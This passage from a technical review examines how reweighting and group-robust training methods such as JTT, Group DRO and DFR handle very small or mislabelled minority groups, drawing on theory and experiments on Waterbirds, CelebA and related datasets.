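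$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right)$$

The core feature describes the label, as a bird's shape does, and the spurious feature describes the shortcut. The $N$ noise features contain no information about the label or the shortcut. When $N$ is very large, each example's noise is almost unique, so the classifier can use it to correct its output for that example without affecting its output for any other, which is what memorisation means in this model.

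The classifier could fit the training data in two ways. It could use the shortcut and memorise the minority, or use the core feature and memorise every example whose core feature is too noisy to give the right answer. Memorisation requires larger parameters, and the maximum-margin classifier is the one that fits the data with the smallest parameters. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues bound the squared size of the parameters $w$ for each strategy:

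$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \leq \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \geq \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

Here $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ are constants. The weight norm needed to use the shortcut grows with the number of minority examples, while the norm needed to use the core feature grows with the size $n$ of the whole training set. If the minority is a small enough share of the data, the shortcut needs a smaller norm.

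An invented example shows the difference between upweighting and subsampling. A training set has 9,900 majority and 100 minority examples. The shortcut is nearly noiseless, while the core feature has $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, so its sign is wrong for 16% of examples.

| Training set | Memorised if the classifier uses the shortcut | Memorised if it uses the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 examples | 100 | about 1,600 |
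| The same, with each minority example repeated 99 times | 100 | about 1,600 |
| 100 majority and 100 minority examples | 100 | about 32 |

Repeating a minority example requires no extra correction, because all its copies have the same noise features and one correction fits them all. Discarding majority examples reduces the correction needed to use the core feature, until it needs less than the spurious feature does. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) also describes a complementary explanation by Chaudhuri and colleagues (2023), which it summarises as a result about the tails of the data. A maximum-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a larger group usually has more of them.

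The main theorem of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues makes the memorisation argument precise under strong conditions. The majority must make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, the minority must have at least 100 examples, the core feature must be noisy ($\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \geq 1$) and the shortcut must be nearly noiseless. In addition, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ must be below an upper limit and $N$ must be sufficiently large. The classifier's worst-group error is then at least two thirds with high probability, with or without weights. By contrast, the reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below one quarter when there are no noise features, the shortcut is noiseless, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$ and data are unlimited in the same proportions. The theorem's conditions imply at least 200,000 majority examples, so it applies to a minority that is extremely rare relative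 to the majority, even if it has more examples than the smallest Waterbirds group.

Their experiments show the same pattern under less extreme conditions. On Waterbirds, they fed features from a fixed, pretrained network into weighted classifiers of different sizes. The best small classifier had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for those large enough to fit every training example. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% and the largest had more than 60%, but a large network trained on a group-balanced subset with 3.4% of the data had 15.1%. In simulations, increasing model size no longer made worst-group error worse when the researchers balanced the groups or removed the shortcut.

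### Do weights matter in the limit?

JTT fixes its weights before the second run, while Group DRO changes them during training. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study a general class of methods that includes both and allows the weights to change at every step. They prove that many of these methods produce essentially the same model as ERM.

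The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss. Each gradient descent step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every example. Reweighting the examples can therefore change the path training takes, but not the solution it converges to.

| Model and loss | Main assumptions | Result after unlimited training |
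|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared loss | Linearly independent inputs, weights that settle at positive values, a small learning rate | Same parameters as ERM |
| Wide fully connected network, squared loss | As above, but with independent gradients at the start, a smooth activation function, a final layer that starts at zero and a width that tends to infinity | Same predictions as ERM |
| Linear, logistic loss | As for the linear model with squared loss | Same maximum-margin direction as ERM |
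| Wide network with a penalty on parameter size | Similar network conditions and a training loss below a small number $\epsilon$ | With squared loss, predictions within order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of unpenalised ERM; with logistic loss, the same class as a maximum-margin model wherever that model's margin is large enough |

In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1, ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same linear model. They still did so with a weak penalty, but not with a strong one, which also kept the training loss above zero. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' use of a strong penalty for JTT on Waterbirds.

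Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the exponential tail of the usual loss. They replace it with a loss that falls as $1/z^{\alpha}$ for large margins. With $\alpha = 1$, an example of weight 100 has loss $100/z$, the same as an unweighted example with one hundredth of the margin. Scaling up all the margins leaves this ratio unchanged, so the weight keeps its influence. For linearly separable data and a small enough learning rate, they prove that the classifier converges to the direction

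$$\hat{\theta}_\alpha = \underset{\|\theta\| = 1}{\arg\min} \sum_i \frac{w_i}{(y_i\, x_i \cdot \theta)^\alpha}$$

where the minimum is over directions that classify every training example correctly. Unlike the maximum-margin classifier, this one depends on the weights $w_i$.

To show that the change can also reduce test error, they study two classes that form clusters around perpendicular centres of equal length $\|\mu\|$. The noise in each coordinate is independent before a possible rotation and has thin tails. The centres must be far enough apart, and the number of dimensions $d$ must be much larger than the number of examples $n$. If the majority class is $\tau$ times as large as the minority, a minority weight between $\tau^3/2$ and $2\tau^3$ gives, with high probability,

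$$\text{test error} \;\leq\; \exp\left(-c\,\frac{n}{\tau}\,\frac{\|\mu\|^4}{d}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. (Here $\tau$ is the class ratio, not the overlap.) In the same setting with Gaussian noise and a large enough imbalance, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least one eighth. The required weight is surprisingly large. A ratio of 19 to 1 calls for a weight of about 6,900 instead of 19, because with this loss the pull of the minority examples grows only with the cube root of their weight.

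This guarantee still depends on the number of minority examples. The quantity $n/\tau$ is between one and two times the minority count, so with the other quantities fixed, fewer minority examples mean a weaker bound. A different loss can make a network respond to the example weights, but it does not remove the sampling noise.

Wang and colleagues also tested the loss on networks that fit all their training data. One test used 2% of CelebA, with 33 images in the smallest group, and another used cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance. In these tests, the new loss with weights beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points of accuracy on balanced test data. With early stopping, its advantage was statistically significant only in the cat-and-dog test.

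The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhai and colleagues prove their results for squared and logistic loss, cite the new loss as a promising exception, and say their theory can extend it to changing weights. They also acknowledge that their theorems assume training without early stopping, and that existing methods can beat ERM on some easy tasks with early stopping. They add that these methods still do not improve significantly on ERM in real applications. JTT's gains on an artificial benchmark such as Waterbirds are compatible with both statements.

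### Early training and data that cannot be fitted

Theory from 2025 and 2026 covers conditions closer to practice. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, point out that even a linear model approaches the maximum-margin solution exponentially slowly. A theorem about the end of training may therefore apply poorly to a network that stops after a few hundred epochs.

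In one experiment, a small network learned to classify four handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Without reweighting, it could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With reweighting, it had learned all these distinctions about equally well by step 70.

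To explain this, they analyse a simplified network with squared loss, small starting parameters and features that it can adjust freely for each training example. If the common classes are $R$ times as large as the rare ones, the delay between learning the first and last distinctions, relative to the time needed for the first, is

$$\Delta T_{\text{ERM}} = \sqrt{R} - 1, \qquad \Delta T_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt{R}+1} - 1$$

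The weights are inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency. At $R = 100$, the relative delay is 9 without weights and about 0.3 with them, but both versions end at the same solution. The model explains when a network fits rare classes but not whether it has learned features that generalise, because it gives each training example its own adjustable features and has no test examples. It also has no shortcut, so applying it to groups within a class is an extrapolation.

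Another way for weights to keep their influence is for the model to be too small to fit all the data. This often happens in last-layer retraining, which keeps a network's existing features and trains only its final linear layer on new data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study this case for two Gaussian classes with opposite means and equal, uncorrelated noise in every direction. They use squared loss and let the number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together, with $d < n$. The weight that gives both classes the same error is

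$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{n_{\text{min}}} + \left(\frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{n_{\text{min}}} - 1\right)\frac{d}{2n_{\text{min}} - d}$$

The usual weight, the ratio of class sizes, is only the first term of the formula. The formula holds only if the minority has more than $d/2$ examples, so scarcity has a definite threshold in this model. The table applies the formula to 1,000 examples with 200 features.

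| Minority examples | Ratio of class sizes | Weight that balances the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 200 | 4 | 7 |
| 150 | 5.7 | 15 |
| 110 | 8.1 | 79 |
| Fewer than 100 | More than 9 | None |

Below the threshold, the minority's error is higher than the majority's at every weight. Above it, $\tilde{\rho}$ gives the lowest possible worst-class error for a weighted classifier, assuming that more weight on a class always lowers its error and raises the other's.

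In this setting, weighting gives a lower error than subsampling, the reverse of the result for networks that memorise. The error under $\tilde{\rho}$ depends on $d$ divided by the effective sample size, which is $4 n_{\text{min}} n_{\text{maj}}/n$ when the two classes have equal total weight. Subsampling leaves $2n_{\text{min}}$ examples, which is a smaller number whenever the classes differ in size. With 200 minority examples out of 1,000, 200 features and class means at distance 2 from the origin, the formulas give an error of 5.5% for weighting and 9.1% for subsampling.

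The threshold can be very low if the existing features are good. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar found that two or three directions captured 99% of the variation in the features of their image networks, and used that number as $d$. They tested their weight on aeroplanes and trucks with only 20 retraining images, one or two of them from the rare class. It balanced accuracy between the classes better than a weight equal to the ratio of class sizes, although the results varied widely between samples.

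## Experiments that make the minority group very small

Waterbirds has 56 training images in its smallest group, and the theory suggests that eight would be much harder to learn from. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several correction methods on groups of eight images, including Group DRO but not JTT. They gave Group DRO the true group of every image, so its failures cannot come from upweighting the wrong examples. JTT would also have had to find the eight images.

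### Eight training images per minority group

Delzer and Bender used five image tasks, each with two classes and one shortcut.

| Task | What the network should recognise | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Whether a small red square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person has blond hair | Gender |
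| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow | Size of the follicle |

Every task except Follicles has two datasets of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class follows the shortcut. The remaining images form two minority groups, each with eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class has both values of the shortcut equally often, while 98% of the other class has the same value. This leaves a single minority group, again with eight training and two validation images. Both classes have 500 images, so these datasets don't have the class imbalance that affected JTT's error sets on Waterbirds. The test sets have at least 400 images per group, except on CelebA Blond,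 where the minority group has 165.

Follicles has only 1,507 images in total, so Delzer and Bender kept its natural proportions. Its smallest group has 93 training images.

For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50 that Liu and colleagues used, starting from random parameters. Liu and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it could recognise many visual features before it was trained on waterbirds. Some of the failures below may come from having to learn every feature from 800 images, not only from the small size of the minority.

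Each correction method then started from the same trained network. Group DRO continued training all the layers with a strong penalty on parameter size, often for several hundred epochs. Researchers normally use Group DRO from the start of training, before a network has learned the shortcut.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrained only the last layer, on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. The smallest group limits the size of this set, so DFR had eight images from each group on most datasets, 32 in total. On Follicles it had 93 from each group. DFR's developers recommend using images that the network has not trained on. Delzer and Bender reused training images, because holding some back would have left even fewer minority images for the first training run. They say the reuse probably made DFR less effective.

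### Results with known groups

The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after correction.

| Dataset | Before, training | Before, test | DFR, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100.0% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 12.5% | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 100.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% |
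| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 100.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 100.0% | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 100.0% | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 100.0% | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
| Follicles | 49.4% | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Group DRO gained more than 30 points on five of the eight datasets with tiny minorities. It had almost no effect on CelebA Blond, where the gain on the symmetric version amounts to two more correct images out of 165. It slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on symmetric CelebA Smiling.

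Some of the large gains are less impressive than they look. On symmetric Squares, worst-group accuracy rose from 1.8% to 50.3%, but random guessing would score about 50% in every group. The mean of the four groups' accuracies was only 61.3%, so the two majority groups, on which the network had been nearly perfect, averaged at most about 72%. Much of the gain came from following the shortcut less, and the network learned only a little about the red square.

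Two numbers describe each Squares image almost completely, so Delzer and Bender could plot the decision boundary. After training with Group DRO, about half of the minority region was on the correct side, but the boundary was irregular and the network was less confident about majority examples.

Asymmetric Camelyon17 is better evidence that reweighting can work with eight minority examples. Worst-group accuracy reached 75.6% and average group accuracy 81.0%, both well above chance. CelebA Blond started from a similar worst-group accuracy but barely improved, so neither the number of minority images nor the network's initial reliance on the shortcut explains the difference. Delzer and Bender suggest that eight images may represent a group less well when the data are more complex. Gender affects many parts of a face, whereas the hospital shows up mainly as a colour cast.

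DFR's results also varied. With eight images per group, it changed worst-group accuracy by at most three points on four datasets and raised it by 14 to 38 points on the other four. On Follicles, with 93 images per group, the gain was 22.7 points.

Delzer and Bender attribute the Follicles result partly to the larger retraining set, but the comparison does not isolate group size. Follicles also has a weaker shortcut, and its network had not fitted all the training data. The measurement is also rough because the smallest group has only 117 images, 93 of them in the training set. That leaves at most 24 test images, each worth at least four percentage points.

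### Too little loss to reweight

On seven of the nine datasets, the network classified every training image correctly, including the minority images, before any correction. It had memorised the eight minority images without learning a rule that worked for others like them. DFR then retrained the last layer on images the network already got right. Delzer and Bender call this accuracy saturation and argue that the loss was too small to change the last layer much.

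The logistic loss shows why weights do not solve this problem. For an example with margin $z$, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

An image on the decision boundary has $z=0$ and a gradient of 0.5. At $z=10$, the gradient is about 0.000045. A weight of 100 raises it to 0.0045, which is still less than a hundredth of the gradient for the image on the boundary. Weights multiply whatever loss remains, so a memorised image can have a large weight and hardly affect training.

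Group DRO has the same difficulty when it starts from a network that has fitted every group. It still did better than DFR on most of these datasets. Delzer and Bender attribute this to the fact that Group DRO uses the whole training set and can change every layer. The strong penalty may also have helped by keeping the loss above zero.

Saturation fits some of the DFR results. Delzer and Bender name Follicles as the only dataset whose retraining images the network had not already fitted almost perfectly. The network classified 81.6% of those images correctly at the start, and DFR worked well. Their accuracy table includes another exception, symmetric CelebA Smiling, where the network correctly classified only one of the eight training images in its worst group. DFR gained 27 points there.

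Other results fit this explanation less well. DFR's largest gain was on asymmetric Squares, where the network had already classified every training image correctly. Images barely on the right side of the boundary can still have substantial loss and gradients, but Delzer and Bender do not report the losses that would show whether this happened. Group DRO failed on symmetric CelebA Smiling even though there was still plenty of loss to reduce.

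Delzer and Bender also tested methods that do more than reweight. One of them, RR-ClArC, estimates the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut, then penalises the network for responding to it. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, which has only eight minority training images, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.6% to 66.1%, compared with 43.0% for Group DRO. RR-ClArC can make better use of the asymmetric data because the class without a minority group has 200 training images with each value of the shortcut. It can estimate the shortcut's direction from those 400 images, whereas Group DRO has only the eight minority images from which to learn that group.

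The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds generated images to the training set. It reached 88.3% on symmetric Squares and 67.9% on asymmetric CelebA Blond. It also used extra information, because a second network trained on balanced data judged the generated images in place of a human expert. Even so, worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17 fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

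### Groups inferred from the network's behaviour

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments without the true group labels. They used spectral relevance analysis, which maps what influenced the network's prediction for each image and clusters similar maps. A person can then label each cluster by whether the network used the shortcut.

This procedure gave usable groups on only five of the nine datasets, even though Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut to look for. They usually marked the clusters by hand because automatic clustering almost never worked, possibly due to the large differences in group size. On Camelyon17, the analysis picked out a black bar across a few images instead of the colour cast. The bar happened to appear in only one class of the symmetric dataset, so the small sample had created an unintended shortcut.

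In the groups inferred for symmetric CelebA Smiling, majority-group errors outnumbered the true members of a tiny minority group, as they can in JTT's error set. Each minority group had ten images across the training and validation sets. The analysis assigned 30 images to one of these groups, but only six belonged there. The other 24 came from a majority group of 490, so an error rate of about 5% was enough to produce four wrong images for every correct one.

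The next table compares worst-group accuracy with true and inferred groups.

| Dataset | Group DRO, true | Group DRO, inferred | DFR, true | DFR, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 50.3% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 58.8% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 4.8% | 40.8% | 34.1% | 18.8% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.6% | 38.6% | 60.5% | 57.5% |
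| Follicles | 66.7% | 59.3% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Inferred groups usually gave worse results than true groups, and on asymmetric Camelyon17 they removed Group DRO's entire gain. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, however, Group DRO did far better with the inaccurate inferred groups than with the true ones. The inaccurate groups are unlikely to have been more informative, and Delzer and Bender attribute reversals like this to the tiny validation sets, which made the choice of the final model unreliable.

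### Choosing a model with two validation images

A correction method produces many candidate models, one per epoch for each combination of settings. Delzer and Bender kept the candidate with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. Getting one more image right raises this average by 12.5 points in a minority group with two validation images, but by about a quarter of a point in a majority group with 98.

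A classifier that is right half the time on the minority gets both images right, and so scores 100%, in a quarter of draws. If another candidate is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent, the worse classifier scores higher in 11% of draws and ties in another 33%. A longer search makes it more likely that some poor classifier scores 100%. With ten candidates that are each right half the time, the chance that at least one does so is $1-0.75^{10}$, or 94%. Real candidates resemble one another, so their errors are not independent, but a search still favours models that happened to get these two images right.

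The uncorrected network for symmetric Camelyon17, for example, misclassified only two of the 200 validation images. Both were from the same minority group, so its validation accuracy on the other minority group was 100%. On the test set, its average group accuracy was 55.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%. If it was nearly perfect on the two majority groups in the test set, its accuracy on the minority group it had classified perfectly in validation was about 12%.

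Delzer and Bender saw the same problem when they tuned P-ClArC, a method that removes the shortcut's direction from one chosen layer of the network. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, the first layer scored best on the validation images, but the sixth gave the best test results. On Squares, where two images can represent a group fairly well, the same layer was best in both validation and testing. Delzer and Bender think Group DRO and DFR suffered less from poor selection because they have fewer settings to tune. But both still needed a stopping point, and the reversal on symmetric CelebA Smiling suggests that this choice alone can go badly wrong.

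### How much JTT depends on validation data

JTT's results also depend on the group labels used for tuning. Liu and colleagues compared tuning for average accuracy with tuning for worst-group accuracy in JTT and two related methods. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss, and reselects those examples throughout training. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the final one and upweights the examples on which the biased model does poorly. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

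| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

On Waterbirds, changing the tuning target changed JTT's result by 24 points, more than the 14-point gap between JTT and ERM. The comparison with ERM also depends on group labels, because Liu and colleagues tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy too.

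They then kept worst-group accuracy as the target but used smaller validation sets. The table adds estimates of how many images from the smallest group remained. These estimates assume that the smaller sets kept the original proportions and that the Waterbirds validation set has the same mix of birds as the test set.

| Validation set | Waterbirds on land | JTT on Waterbirds | Blond men | JTT on CelebA |
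|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | about 133 | 86.7% | 182 | 81.1% |
| One fifth | about 27 | 84.0% | about 36 | 81.1% |
| One tenth | about 13 | 86.9% | about 18 | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | about 7 | 76.0% | about 9 | 82.2% |

The paper's table caption says that performance drops on CelebA at one twentieth of the size, but the figures in the table show the drop on Waterbirds and a slight improvement on CelebA. Nine blond men in the validation set were enough to choose good settings for CelebA, so a small validation group does not always lead to a bad choice. It does less harm when most of the candidate settings perform similarly.

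A formula from Garg and colleagues gives a sense of the uncertainty. When deciding how deep to make their tree of easy and hard examples, they ignore a fall in estimated worst-group accuracy unless it exceeds

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the best score so far and $n$ is the number of validation images in the worst group. For a score of 86.7%, this margin is about 6 points with 133 images, 18 points with 13 and 25 points with seven. The formula is rough for such small groups, but it suggests that seven waterbirds on land could not reliably separate a model at 87% from one at 76%.

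Even the smallest of these validation sets had a larger share of minority examples than the training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 11% of the evenly split validation set, compared with 1.2% of the training set. By this estimate, the full validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. Drawing validation images in the training proportions would take about 600 images to get seven waterbirds on land, and about 11,000 to get 133. Delzer and Bender make a similar criticism of earlier evaluations, and they gave their own validation sets the same imbalance as the training data.

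Newer methods can be less sensitive to tuning. In 2026 work on optimal transport, Jo and colleagues chose all settings by average validation accuracy and used no group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.3%, compared with 90.9% when they used the labels. In a separate test, they cut the set of group-labelled images that guides the weights from 599 to about 60 and still reached 89.8%. They say tuning without group labels can work if the validation data represent the test data. The evenly split Waterbirds validation set nearly meets that condition, but a random sample from a population with a tiny minority would not.

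### When the minority changes between training and testing

A small group can also leave out whole kinds of example. Suppose a tenth of a minority group has some feature, such as glasses. The probability that eight randomly chosen examples all lack it is $0.9^8$, or 43%. With 56 examples, the probability is 0.3%. With two validation images, it is 81%, so tuning on them would often fail to reveal that the feature was missing from the training examples.

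Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested an extreme version of this problem. They changed three standard datasets so that the minority group in training differed from the one in testing:

- In Waterbirds, the training images of waterbirds on land showed only waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, and the test images showed only seabirds, such as gulls and puffins.
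- In CelebA, the blond men in the training set had no glasses, and those in the test set all wore them.
- In a set of coloured handwritten digits, the minority digits were upright in training and lay on their side in testing.

They compared their own method with four others that use known groups, including Group DRO and DFR. They reported JTT results only for the original datasets, so its performance under these changes is unknown.

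| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, changed | DFR, original | DFR, changed | New method, original | New method, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 59.8% | 28.0% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 91.7% | 90.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The change lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by almost 30 points, although its average accuracy stayed close to 92%. CelebA's original training set has 1,387 blond men, and relatively few of them wear glasses. The minority was therefore far larger than eight images, but giving more weight to men without glasses did not teach the network to recognise blond hair on men who wear them.

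With correct labels, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the original Waterbirds groups and 91.7% on the groups with a changed minority. It had earlier appeared to improve when the minority changed. Jo and colleagues traced this to the original dataset's labeling of three landbird species as waterbirds, a mistake they had corrected only in the changed dataset. The shift may be mild because seabirds and waterfowl look similar.

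Because reweighting cannot supply the missing kinds of example, the new method also varies the examples themselves. It takes the features that the network computes for an image, moves them a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, and trains the network to classify the result correctly. If $z_i$ denotes the features of image $i$ and $y_i$ its label, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \; \max_{\|z' - z_i\| \leq \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} L_\theta(z', y_i)$$

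When $\epsilon = 0$, this is ordinary Group DRO. The distance $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ scales with group size in the same way as the adjustment Sagawa and colleagues added to Group DRO, so smaller groups get larger changes.

To choose $\epsilon$ without using test images, Jo and colleagues arrange each group's training images in a line, with similar images close together. They hold out the fifth at one end for validation, repeat this with the other end, and pick the value that works best for the minority. In the smallest Waterbirds group, one end of the line contained mostly birds with long beaks and the other mostly birds with short ones. That group has only 56 images, so each held-out fifth contains about 11, and this procedure also becomes unreliable when the minority is very small.

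On the changed CelebA data, the method's worst-group accuracy was 12 points higher than Group DRO's but 18 points lower than on the original data.

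## Experiments with mislabelled or wrongly selected examples

Several experiments that changed the contents of the upweighted set suggest that wrong labels do much more harm than correctly labelled majority images. JTT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds even though more than half of its error set was waterbirds on water, which follow the shortcut. With other error sets, JTT has done far worse than ERM.

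### Swaps and removals in JTT's error set

Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.0%, whereas removing all the waterbirds on water lowered it by 6 points. They conclude that the mix of groups in the error set matters, but the exact images do not seem to.

The swap is a weak test for the smallest group. The error set already held 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so the swap could add at most seven new ones.

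The total weight of each group helps explain why the removal did harm. The table uses the estimated group counts for JTT's error set and assumes that $\lambda$ stayed at 100.

| | No upweighting | JTT's error set | Error set without waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 3,900 | about 3,900 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | about 4,900 | about 4,900 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 7,000 | about 7,000 |
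| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 14,500 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds' share of weight on land | 2% | 56% | 56% |
| Waterbirds' share of weight on water | 85% | 67% | 13% |

With the full error set, waterbirds carried a little over half of the weight among images with land backgrounds and two thirds among those with water backgrounds, so the background was a poor guide to the label. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set made a water background strong evidence for a landbird, creating a new shortcut in the opposite direction. The majority images in the error set had therefore kept the upweighting from overcorrecting.

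### Extra majority images and missed minority images

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, used a fully trained network to look for minority images. Kumar reasoned that such a network has memorised the exceptions to the shortcut, so its predictions for them change more easily. The method blurred each Waterbirds training image and flagged it if the prediction changed.

The method flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 in the two minority groups, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and sampled the four resulting sets equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true groups.

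Kumar argues that recall matters more than precision for this purpose, because upweighting a majority image by mistake does little harm, while a missed minority image keeps its low weight. The experiment is consistent with this but does not test it, because Kumar did not vary recall and precision separately. It also covers only one dataset and one training run.

The extra images did reduce the weight on minority images in Kumar's scheme, because each of the four sets supplies a quarter of the samples and the majority images in a flagged set take up part of that quarter. About 255 of the flagged landbirds were on land and 130 on water, so landbirds on water made up about 9% of the samples, compared with 25% under the true groups. Their accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, while the true groups gave 89.7%.

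A comparison by Liu and colleagues also suggests that recall matters. On CelebA, they set CVaR DRO to upweight the 0.85% of examples with the highest loss, almost exactly the proportion of examples that are blond men. Its precision for blond men was slightly higher than that of JTT's error set, but it upweighted only 13% of them, while JTT upweighted almost 95%. CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy was about 17 points lower than JTT's. Recall may not explain the whole difference, because CVaR DRO also keeps changing which examples it upweights.

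### JTT's upsampling with better groups

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, found that JTT wrongly grouped many minority examples with majority ones. Their method, SPARE, trains a network for one or two epochs on the standard benchmarks, clusters the examples of each class by the network's outputs, and then samples examples from small clusters more often. To find out how much SPARE's better groups contributed, they also combined them with other ways of training the final model on Waterbirds.

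| Source of groups | Training of final model | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | JTT's upsampling | 83.1% ± 3.5 | 90.6% |
| SPARE | JTT's upsampling | 86.2% ± 3.6 | 92.0% |
| SPARE | Group DRO | 87.6% ± 0.8 | 89.4% |
| SPARE | SPARE's sampling | 91.6% ± 0.8 | 96.2% |

Using SPARE's better groups with JTT's upsampling raised the result by 3.1 points, although the paper's text gives the gain as 4.5. Both figures are uncertain because results varied by about 3.5 points between runs. There would be no gain compared with the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues had reported for JTT with its own error set. How the final model used SPARE's groups made a larger difference of 5.4 points. SPARE also selected few majority images by mistake, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of recall and precision.

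Yang and colleagues also tested JTT on Restricted ImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs in nine broad classes. SPARE had shown that networks associate green leaves with insects, so they labelled the backgrounds of the insect and frog images by hand. JTT found 82.6% of the minority examples, compared with 92.8% for SPARE. Relative to ERM, JTT raised accuracy on minority frogs from 80.8% to 92.3% but lowered accuracy on minority insects from 91.7% to 75.0%, which left its worst-group accuracy below ERM's. SPARE exceeded 92% on both groups. Yang and colleagues suggest that in realistic data, the misclassified examples are likely to include outliers and mislabelled examples, which makes heavy upweighting risky.

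### Wrong group labels with correct class labels

A wrong group label makes a method upweight the wrong example, but the example's class label is still correct. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of error in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, though they did not run JTT. They flipped the recorded shortcut attribute of some examples at random, then retrained the last layer of a network with weights inversely proportional to group size.

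Their theory covers two classes of equal size and two equally small minority groups. All four groups have Gaussian features with the same spread, and data are unlimited. If each minority group has a true share $\pi_0$ of the data and a fraction $p$ of the attributes are wrong, its apparent share is

$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0\right)$$

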